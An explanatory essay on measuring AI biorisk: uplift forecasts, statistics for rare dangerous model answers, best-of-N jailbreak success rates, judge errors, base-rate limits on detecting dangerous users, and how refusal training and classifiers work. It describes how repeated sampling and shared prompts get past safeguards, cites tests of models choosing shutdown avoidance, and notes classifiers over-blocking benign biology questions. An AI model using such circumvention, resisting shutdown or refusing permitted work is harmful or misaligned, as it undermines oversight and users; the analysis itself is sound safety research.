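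The two sides may both be right, but about different stages of AI progress. In Righetti's baseline, PhDs account for about 70 percent of the expected attacks, because they are more able and, he assumes, at least ten times as likely to try. In his AI scenario, his central figures imply that PhDs account for only about a fifth. The main danger would therefore move from experts to novices as chatbots improved. This depends heavily on the tenfold assumption, though. He defends it by arguing that biologists are more aware of the option and that people are more likely to attempt something they expect to succeed at. By the second argument, novices should also become more willing to try as chatbots make them more capable, so he doubles their willingness in the AI scenario.

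Uplift to experts could also raise the risk, even if few of them want to hurt anyone. Righetti's model mostly concerns known viruses, which some experts can already make. Help in finding a new and deadlier virus would raise the number of deaths per successful attack rather than the chance of success, and only a skilled person could use it. Experts are also likely to benefit first, since they can use advice that is still too patchy for a beginner. A company that waits for novices to succeed in a trial before tightening its safeguards could by then have released several models that help experts.

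### Are such attacks too rare to forecast?

Sceptics have good reason to distrust all these numbers. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes how, after Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. In a 2005 survey organised by Senator Richard Lugar, experts put the chance of an attack with such a weapon within five years at about 50 percent. Two decades later, no terrorist has caused mass casualties with a biological weapon. One miss can't refute a 50 percent forecast, but the experts do seem to err habitually in the same direction, as they did over the Active Site trial.

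The evidence about AI was also weak when the debate began. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the existing studies immature and often speculative. Lentzos and colleagues called the anticipated risk hypothetical and worried that it would draw attention away from other dangers. Laboratory trials since then have partly filled the gap in evidence, but they measure skill, and the sceptics' deeper objection concerns the other factors in the formula.

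A decade without an epidemic of this kind would do little to show which group of forecasters was right. The chance of such a decade is 97 percent if the true risk is 0.3 percent a year, and 86 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

Still, developers have to release their models under some set of rules, and a company that refuses to estimate the risk is in practice relying on an unstated guess. An explicit risk model at least lets people see where they disagree. Someone who thinks Righetti has overestimated willingness can change that number and recalculate the risk.

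Estimates of how much AI would multiply the risk also vary less than estimates of the risk itself. Righetti's figure is seven, his subject experts' is about three, and the institute's first survey implies five. In the later survey, by contrast, a quarter of the forecasters put the baseline at 0.005 percent or less and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Multiplying the risk by five adds 0.02 percentage points to the first figure and 4 points to the second. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that means 20 extra expected deaths a year with the lower baseline and 4,000 with the higher one.

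## How can developers estimate failures too rare to appear in tests?

Ordinary tests are a poor way to measure how often a model gives dangerous answers when those answers are rare. Suppose a model fails on one request in a million. A test of 10,000 requests would have about a 1 percent chance of showing any failure, while a billion comparable requests from users would produce about 1,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour nobody saw during development can become prominent after release simply because so many people use the model.

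### What a clean test proves

If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its developer can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a model that fails at rate p passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n.

Ten thousand clean tests put the rate below 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and they have to be independent. Three million rewordings of the same 100 questions would provide very little evidence about a topic that none of the 100 questions covers.

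Benchmarks make rare failures easier to measure because they contain a larger share of dangerous requests than ordinary use does. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the model answers one dangerous request in 100. The overall failure rate is one in a million, but a test of 10,000 dangerous requests would show about 100 failures. To estimate failures per month, the company would also need to know how many dangerous requests it gets, and finding the rare users who send them is a separate problem. This method stops working when the model refuses nearly every dangerous request, as a well-protected model should.

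### Forecasting the worst request

If a model refuses all 1,000 dangerous requests in a test, the result doesn't show how close it came to answering any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates each request's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the request draws a specified kind of answer. One of the 1,000 requests might have a one-in-50 chance of drawing such an answer and another a one-in-a-billion chance.

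Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a large service will receive some that are worse than anything in the test. The method forecasts how much worse:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of requests that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach the higher scores.
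4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in n exceeds, Q = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability, exp(−exp(−Q)).

This method forecasts the worst elicitation probability among n requests. As an invented example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 10⁻⁶ probability of drawing a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend holds, it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests would then draw a dangerous answer about one time in 60, even though the model would almost certainly have refused all 1,000 test requests if the developer had tried each once.

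The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight. They offer some theoretical reasons for this choice, but the best argument for it is that it worked fairly well in their tests.

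Those tests covered ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, and another model wrote 100,000 requests for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

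The average combines good forecasts with very bad ones. The new method came within one order of magnitude of the truth 72 percent of the time. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer would not know beforehand which kind of forecast it had. Larger tests helped, and 86 percent of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within one order of magnitude.

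Measuring a tiny probability by sampling answers takes a lot of computation, so in most of these experiments the researchers instead computed the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a key word in it, although a model can give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled real answers to 10,000 requests and looked for the key word anywhere in the text. The method then predicted correctly 75 percent of the time whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half. However, finding a key word in an answer does not show that anybody could use the answer.

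The method did better on a different kind of behaviour. Jones and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or keep it from being shut down. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

All these forecasts extend over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking longer ones would require millions or billions of requests. Going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones would mean extending the line over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, which seems optimistic for a line that depends on ten points. In one of their applications, the forecasts overestimated the true probability, which is safer than underestimating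 it, and the error grew with the length of the extrapolation.

### Sampling from a less safe model

A forecast of this kind needs good elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure them with much less computation by using importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. The researchers alter the model internally so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and then correct for the alteration.

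For a given request, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. From k answers by the altered model, the estimate is

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it once in five. The altered model gives it 2,000 times as often, so each appearance counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 100 harmful ones. Together they count as 0.05 of a failure, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000, the original model's true rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95 percent of the time.

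Real answers vary in their wording, so the researchers calculate a separate ratio for each one from the probabilities that the two models assign to its text. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely from sample to sample. If the altered model hardly ever gives a harmful answer that the original gives more often, that answer will usually be missing from the sample, and it will have a very large weight when it does appear. Angell and colleagues therefore keep the altered model fairly close to the original and choose the version that should give the steadiest estimates.

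The researchers report matching the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and estimating probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The paper gives no single figure for the error, but in its plots most estimates from 1,000 altered answers lie close to those from 10,000 ordinary ones.

Ordinary sampling is an unreliable benchmark for the rarest answers, though. If a model fails once in 10,000 tries on average, a test of 10,000 samples will find no failures about 37 percent of the time. The comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no failure. Some of the paper's other estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to check with any feasible amount of ordinary sampling. The savings are well supported for moderately rare answers, but confidence in the method's accuracy for extremely rare ones rests mostly on the mathematics.

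The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which developers have for their own models but outside testers usually have only for open-weight models. Angell and colleagues used small open-weight models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They also looked only at single replies, whereas someone troubleshooting an experiment would have a long conversation.

### Rare inputs

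In Angell and colleagues' setting, the request is fixed and the answer varies by chance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had earlier asked how likely a random input was to produce one particular output. Their models always gave the most likely output, so only the input was random.

Wu and Hilton worked with very small models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were artificial strings, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code, and the output was a single token (a word or piece of a word). This let them find the true probabilities by brute force, with more than four billion samples for each kind of input. They then chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find such outputs reliably.

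Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that made the output more likely, gave the best estimates. The alternative was to record the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to them and extrapolate into its tail. This did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the alternative because importance sampling has to find an example of the failure, which is sometimes practically impossible even though the failure exists.

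The results in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) support that concern. In the same setting, the search for inputs often found none that produced the rarest outputs, so the estimate was zero. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu instead break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, a one-in-a-billion event can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance that is easy to estimate.

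The newer method usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A developer worried about mass-casualty misuse would probably rather overestimate the risk, although doing so systematically could lead it to refuse requests from many legitimate biologists.

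None of this work shows that anyone can estimate the chance of a dangerous biology answer from a modern chatbot. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a company that feared one particular token could filter it out, but that the outputs people worry about are long.

### Asking again

A low elicitation probability protects less well against someone who asks repeatedly than against someone who asks once. If a request has probability p of drawing a dangerous answer and each try is independent, the chance of at least one such answer in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1/1,000, this chance is 0.1 percent for one try, about 10 percent for 100 tries, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000.

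Angell and colleagues sent five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. A language model scored the answers. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one answer judged harmful.

| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
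| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look similarly safe in the first column and very different in the second. The average failure rate doesn't show this difference because it doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. With an average of 1 percent, every request might have a 1 percent chance of success on each try, in which case 100 tries per request will succeed at least once on about 63 percent of requests. But if one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do, 100 tries will still succeed on only 1 percent.

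Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict the effect of many attempts from a few. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after N tries then falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α depends on how many requests have probabilities close to zero. If A(n) is the share that succeeded within n tries, the prediction for a larger number N is

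A(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if 60 percent of requests succeeded within 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 84 percent should succeed within 1,000. With 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method. They also found that one kind of attack was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A company that compares safeguards using single tries may therefore choose the wrong one.

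Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted numbers apply only to the requests, attack and judge used to produce them. The formula also implies that every request eventually succeeds, which can't be true if the model lacks the information to answer.

Repeated attempts also help real users most when they already know enough to recognise a good answer. Sending a company's chatbot the same dangerous request thousands of times is also conspicuous, although nobody would notice it on a privately run open-weight model.

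### Mistakes by the judge

When an automatic judge checks 10,000 answers to each request, even rare mistakes can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would seem to have drawn a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, only 17.9 percent of requests to Olmo drew a flag, so the judge can have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of Olmo's answers, unless its mistakes were concentrated on a few requests. But other models' refusals may have been harder to judge, so some of the higher figures could be inflated.

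The problem is worse when someone uses a judge to measure a very low rate directly. If θ is the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives an equivalent formula and notes that the measured rate is unbiased only if the judge is perfect. If the true rate is one in a million and the judge has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, the measured rate is about one in 1,000. That is a thousand times too high, because nearly all the outputs the judge flags are false positives. Improving the recall to 100 percent would barely change the result. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about rare violations of content rules, where false positives affect the measured rate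 far more than missed cases do and push it up.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to remove this bias for judges in general. The developer estimates the judge's error rates on answers that people have checked, then solves the formula for θ. The method is simple but impractical for failures this rare. To estimate a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 to within one in a million, the developer would need people to check about a billion harmless answers.

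Having people check only the flagged answers is much less work than having them check every answer. In a million answers, this judge would flag about 1,000 harmless ones and perhaps one dangerous one, and a small team could read them all. Their review would remove the false positives, but it would not find dangerous answers that the judge missed. The judge could miss many of the answers that matter most, such as expert advice that looks like ordinary science. Specialists can also disagree about how to assess an answer, as scientists and AI companies did over the conversations in the New York Times.

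### Will future requests look like the tested ones?

Jones and colleagues assume that users' requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that users don't adapt to the model. An estimate for a single wording of a request is a poor guide to the risk from its topic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguard, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case it went from zero to 14 percent.

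They then used 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were good. But the split seems to have been random across all 7,725 rewordings, so nearly every request in the larger group would have had a close variant in the smaller one. This is decent evidence that the method can handle new wordings, but little evidence that it can handle new subjects.

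Developers can get realistic test requests by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method the company now uses alongside its other safety tests. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations, keeps the beginning of each, and has the new model write the next reply. It uses the share of bad replies to predict the share after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the two main remaining problems are simulating enough conversations and detecting failures in them sensitively enough. OpenAI also found that WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, gave "surprisingly accurate" predictions of real failure rates, so outside researchers could use the method without access to private data.

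Simulated deployment estimates fairly common failures in ordinary use well, but is less suited to mass-casualty misuse. If one conversation in a million concerns an attack, a simulation of 100,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including one. Past conversations also can't show how users will respond to a new model, which matters if upgrades bring more dangerous requests, as ChatGPT's upgrades reportedly did in 2025.

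Attackers who adapt make failures even harder to estimate. If someone learns from each refusal and changes the request, his chances improve faster than the formula for independent tries predicts. He can also share what he learns. Suppose only one request in a million has a 50% chance of producing a dangerous answer. If somebody posts that request online and 10,000 people copy it, the chatbot will give about 5,000 dangerous answers, even though the model hasn't changed since it passed its tests.

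Developers can search for such requests before release, which is called red-teaming. Jones and colleagues point out that red-teaming can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others entirely, so it doesn't replace an estimate of how often failures will happen. They suggest also tracking the highest elicitation probability in real traffic after release and updating the forecast as it rises. This could show that a model was getting close to a dangerous answer before it gave one, but it would detect a jailbreak that worked well from the start only after someone had used it.

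## Why is one dangerous user in a million hard to find?

Even a very accurate detector would mostly flag innocent people, because there are so many more of them. If a service had 1.2 billion users and one in a million was dangerous, there would be 1,200 dangerous users. A detector that caught 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 1,188 dangerous users and about 1.2 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be right.

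Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the result for any detector. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f).

False positives matter far more here than missed cases, as they do for an automatic judge of rare answers. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million.

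The rate of one in a million is an assumption, because nobody knows the true rate. If one user in 100,000 were dangerous, about 1 percent of flags would be correct, compared with about 0.01 percent if one in ten million were. The rate also depends heavily on whether "dangerous" means everyone who would like to kill many people or only those who would try.

A flag is still strong evidence. It raises the probability that a user is dangerous from one in a million to one in 1,000, but one in 1,000 is a small probability. The same detector would be excellent at finding something more common. Schneier (2007), in *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, cites credit card fraud as a success for automated searches and says that thieves steal and misuse about 1 percent of American cards each year. At that base rate, about 91 percent of this detector's flags would be right.

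Computer security had the same problem decades ago. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. At one in 1,000, only 2 percent would be right, and nobody would pay attention to them. Studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to Axelsson that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

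### Adding a second detector

A company could run a second, more careful detector on only the users the first one flags. Suppose it catches 95 percent of the dangerous users passed to it, which leaves 1,129 of the original 1,200. The precision then depends on how many of the 1.2 million false alarms it also flags. The last column of the table assumes that a human reviewer needs five minutes for each flag.

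| | Users flagged | Dangerous users among them | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 1,201,000 | 1,188 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Second detector passes 0.1% of false alarms | 2,300 | 1,129 | 48% | 190 |
| Second detector passes 5% of false alarms | 61,000 | 1,129 | 2% | 5,100 |

A company would expect the 48 percent if both detectors had a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent and made their mistakes independently, so that together they wrongly flagged one innocent user in a million. But the innocent people who reach the second detector are the 1.2 million whose conversations looked most like an attacker's. A crime novelist's poisoning scene that triggered the first detector may well trigger the second, particularly if both read the same text or learned from the same examples. So a second detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary users could easily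 flag 5 percent of these 1.2 million.

Developers should therefore test a second detector on people the first wrongly flagged. A test on ordinary users could make a system with 2 percent precision appear to have 48 percent. The second detector also helps more if it has different information, such as whether the user works in a poison-control centre, though a chatbot company often cannot check this.

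Correlated errors also affect repeated screening. In 2003 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned that a system that was wrong about 0.1 percent of Americans every month could mislabel as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this figure assumes errors are largely independent from month to month, an assumption that could inflate the total as much as tenfold. They are surely right that the system would mostly flag the same people again. Fewer innocent people would therefore come under suspicion, but running the detector again would do little to clear them.

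Jensen and colleagues thought that critics of data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records, were too pessimistic in other ways. They simulated 5,000 people in groups of five, 2 percent of which were dangerous. A first pass gave each person a suspicion score, and a second pass averaged that score with those of the person's contacts. Innocent people with high scores usually had contacts with low scores, while members of a dangerous group raised each other's scores. The second pass therefore made fewer mistakes than the first when both found the same share of the dangerous people.

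This is a real improvement, but the method would help much less with chatbot users. The simulated base rate was 20,000 times the one assumed here. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method would provide almost no advantage against attackers who have no contact with one another, and many of the attackers who have used chatbots acted alone. They also note that members of an innocent group may share a trait that misleads the first pass, in which case averaging would make the whole group look guilty. A class of toxicology students is one example.

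### Recall is mostly guesswork

The example gave the detector a recall of 99 percent, but a real company could not establish such a figure. It can estimate how many flags are wrong by investigating a sample of the flagged users. Estimating how many dangerous users it has missed is much harder, according to the National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), part of a study of counter-terrorism and privacy.

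The council suggests that airports could open some unflagged bags at random to see what their scanners miss. Passengers often pack forbidden things by mistake, so a modest sample will contain some. Dangerous chatbot users are far too rare for the same check to work. If the detector's recall is 99 percent, it misses 12 dangerous users, and a check of 10,000 random unflagged users has about a 0.01 percent chance of including one of them. If its recall is only 50 percent, it misses 600, and the chance is still only about 0.5 percent. The check would almost certainly find nobody in either case, and even if it included a dangerous user, the reviewer might not recognise him.

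A company can also plant test conversations written by people posing as attackers, much as an airport can test its scanner with a fake weapon. This measures recall only for the kinds of attackers the company's staff can imagine. A real attacker may be vaguer or more careful, or may never mention violence.

A company can also estimate a detector's recall from users who later turned out to be attackers. If there were ten and the detector had flagged seven, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall would run from about 35 to 93 percent. These ten might also differ from dangerous users who were never caught, since attacks or arrests brought all ten to light. The worst mistake would be to count only the dangerous users whom reviewers had confirmed among the flags, because this leaves out everyone the detector missed and so gives every detector a recall of 100 percent.

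### Too few attackers to learn from

Card companies can build fraud detectors from many thousands of known cases a year. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argue that terrorism provides no comparable data, because there are only one or two major incidents every few years and each is different. The National Research Council knew of no data set that correctly labelled both terrorists and other people. Targeted attacks are rare too. A U.S. Secret Service study found 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American official or public figure in 50 years.

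Without examples, a detector can only look for unusual behaviour. The council expected little from this because ordinary people often do unusual things, such as travelling somewhere new or withdrawing more money than before. Considering more characteristics together makes the problem worse, because more people will have an odd combination of them.

Jonas and Harper give an example of how poorly such a search can do even with hindsight. In the days after 11 September 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company, searched its records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including religion and ethnicity. His list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats included five of the 19 hijackers.

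More than 99 percent of the list was wrong, and 14 hijackers were missing from it. Jonas and Harper conclude that this kind of analysis is essentially useless, which seems a little harsh on the list itself. Nineteen people among nearly 300 million Americans is about one in 16 million, whereas Asher's list contained one hijacker for every 240 names. If he could have produced it a month earlier, it would have been a remarkable place to start looking. But he made it already knowing what kind of attack had happened, so it isn't evidence that he could have made it beforehand.

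Jonas and Harper would rather start from known suspects. The CIA had already linked two of the hijackers to al-Qaeda, and both were living in the United States under their own names. The base-rate formula supports this approach. If an outside tip narrowed the search to a group in which one person in 100 was dangerous, 91 percent of the imaginary detector's flags would be correct, as in the credit card example.

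A month after their paper appeared, Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, defended data mining before a US Senate committee. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) responds to the shortage of examples by proposing to look for the more common activities that come before an attack, such as identity theft or acquiring weapons, and to combine the results. He also suggests having specialists devise realistic plots. This would provide more training material, but it would also train the detector to find identity thieves and people who buy weapons, few of whom are planning an attack.

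Chatbot companies have one important advantage over the intelligence agencies, because chatbot users sometimes write down what they intend to do. The older argument was mostly about phone, travel and purchase records, from which a system had to guess people's intentions. A language model can recognise a written plan to attack a school without needing examples of thousands of earlier attackers, so the shortage of examples matters less for users who state their intentions, though it matters as much as before for those who don't.

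### Different people, the same questions

Novelists, medical students, doctors and researchers can all have innocent reasons to ask the same questions as an attacker, and Anthropic could not tell whether anyone in its five biological cases meant harm.

Better detectors help only if the conversation contains something that distinguishes innocent users from attackers. Suppose that one user in 10,000 has an innocent conversation that looks exactly like an attacker's. That is 120,000 people, or 100 for each dangerous user. A detector that catches every dangerous user would then have a precision of about 1 percent at best. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but any such group limits precision in this way, and neither a more intelligent detector nor more computing power can remove the limit.

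Specialists in threat assessment have dealt with a related problem for decades. Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995), in *Threat Assessment*, distinguish making a threat from posing one. Many people who make threats are only venting anger and never pose any danger, while some who do pose a danger never threaten anyone. The guide therefore tells investigators to look for behaviour connected with an attack, such as taking an interest in particular targets, getting or practising with weapons, and following or approaching a possible victim.

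A detector that reads chats may mainly find people who make threats. Someone who types that he wants to kill everybody at work is easy to flag, but he may forget about it within hours and be much less dangerous than someone who politely asks when a building is busiest. Chats can reveal some of the behaviour that Fein and colleagues describe, such as a growing interest in one school, but following a victim or practising with a gun happens outside the chat.

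*Can threat assessment help police prevent mass public shootings?* retrospectively applied threat assessment to people who had carried out such shootings. It found that the approach could be effective, but that people under-report threats and that a threat's content and source are problematic guides to the actual risk. A company that automatically reads its users' conversations may partly solve the reporting problem, but it would still have to judge the risk, usually with less information about the person than a school or an employer has.

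### What happens after a flag

The numbers so far make detection look almost hopeless. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) reached a similar view of government data mining. The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008) quotes the report's conclusion that automatically identifying terrorists is "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal".

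Taipale's best reply is that a flag should trigger only further screening, with no serious consequences until someone has found more evidence. He points out that an American court in 1971 endorsed a behavioural profile for picking out possible hijackers, although 94 percent of the passengers it selected for a search were unarmed. That error rate is defensible when an innocent passenger loses a few minutes and an armed one might seize the plane. Jonas and Harper note that companies accept similar error rates in advertising because a letter sent to the wrong person costs them about a dollar.

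The trade-off is easy to write down. If p is the precision, B the benefit of acting against a dangerous user and C the cost of doing the same to an innocent one, acting is worthwhile when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

When one flag in 1,000 is right, the benefit has to be about 1,000 times the cost. Whether it is depends on the response.

Refusing to answer passes this test most easily. About 1.2 million innocent users, or one in 1,000, would have a request refused. That would be a nuisance for most of them and worse for a doctor with a poisoned patient. The company also wouldn't need to work out who the user is or what he wants, only whether the answer is too dangerous to give to everyone who might be asking.

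Human review takes more time. At five minutes a flag, the first detector alone would create 100,000 hours of work. Reviewers would spend most of that time reading innocent people's private conversations, which the National Research Council counts as a harm in itself. Reviewers who see 999 false alarms for every real one may also stop reading carefully, as Axelsson feared. A good second detector would cut the work to about 190 hours, which one or two people could do in a month. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* suggests waiting for a time before acting on an alarm, as a compromise between investigating every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting may let the company see more evidence, but it could be disastrous if the user is about to attack.

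An innocent person who is banned can lose years of saved work, and a dangerous one may open another account. It would be very hard to justify 1.2 million bans to remove 1,188 dangerous people, some of whom would return within a week.

A police visit needs far better evidence. At a precision of 48 percent, the police would still visit about 1,200 innocent people, and at 2 percent, about 60,000. A visit can also do harm when the flag is right. Fein and colleagues warn that an interview may make a desperate, suicidal person feel that time is running out and push him into violence. But officers can learn things that no chat contains, such as whether he has a gun, and they can get him help.

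Taipale's reply has a weakness, which is that mild consequences may become more serious. Jonas and Harper worry that successive searches would add innocent people to lists of suspects and expose them to increasingly invasive surveillance. The same could happen to a chatbot user writing a novel if each new reviewer treats his earlier flags as independent evidence, when they may all come from the same misunderstanding about the book.

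Most detectors produce a score, so a company can refuse requests at a fairly low score and consider calling the police only at a very high one. Suppose a stricter cut-off catches 30 percent of the dangerous users and flags only one innocent user in ten million. It would flag 360 dangerous people and 120 innocent ones, a precision of 75 percent. The other 840 dangerous users would fall below the cut-off, but the company could still refuse to answer many of their questions.

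## How well do refusals and classifiers block dangerous answers?

Refusals are easier to justify than bans or police visits, but they protect people only if they are hard to get around. The best-documented safeguards stop most known attacks and block only about one request in 2,000 in ordinary use. Skilled people have still got past several versions, typically after tens of hours of work. The safeguards also block biologists much more often than other users. In the summer of 2026, for example, Anthropic's strictest version reportedly blocked a question about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly.

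### Where a dangerous answer can be stopped

In refusal training, developers show a model many harmful requests before release and reward it for declining them, until it usually declines. This adds almost no computation to each answer, and the model can decline kindly or suggest a crisis line. But the training doesn't reliably remove harmful information from the model, so a jailbreak may still extract it.

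Classifiers can block a dangerous answer even when the chatbot doesn't refuse. One can check each request before the chatbot answers, and another can check the answer as it is generated. Because users see the answer a piece at a time, the second classifier has to determine whether to stop the answer before it is complete.

Probes look inside the model. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe turns these into a score:

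score = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled conversations, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs very little.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared refusal training and classifiers on a sample of prompts from people who had tried to defeat such safeguards. A prompt succeeded if the answer scored at least half as high for harmful detail as a typical answer from a model without safety training. About 16 percent of the prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14 percent against one with refusal training. Adding a classifier on requests cut this to 2 percent, and adding one on answers cut it to 0.5 percent.

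The 16 percent looks oddly low for an unprotected model, probably because the attackers had changed their questions so much that even a fully cooperative answer no longer contained what they wanted. The comparison also understates how well refusal training works in ordinary use, because all of these prompts were deliberate attacks. Refusal training works much better against people who simply ask, as Angell and colleagues' results for single answers showed for most models.

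### Written rules and invented examples

Anthropic introduced Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should restrict and permit. For chemical weapons, it restricts help with acquiring controlled chemicals and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted content, a classifier tends to flag the whole subject.

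There are far too few real attackers to learn from, so the researchers generated their examples:

1. A model without safety training writes requests covering the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any cases where the first one refused by accident.
3. The researchers translate and reword the examples and combine them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
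4. A model invents further attacks for the classifiers to learn from.
5. The researchers train language models on the results, together with a large pool of harmless text.

If the company becomes worried about something new, it can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for anybody to attempt it.

After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If sₜ is the score after token t and τ is the threshold, the system stops the answer as soon as

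max(s₁, s₂, …, sₜ) > τ.

It uses the highest score so far because it can't take back text that the user has already read.

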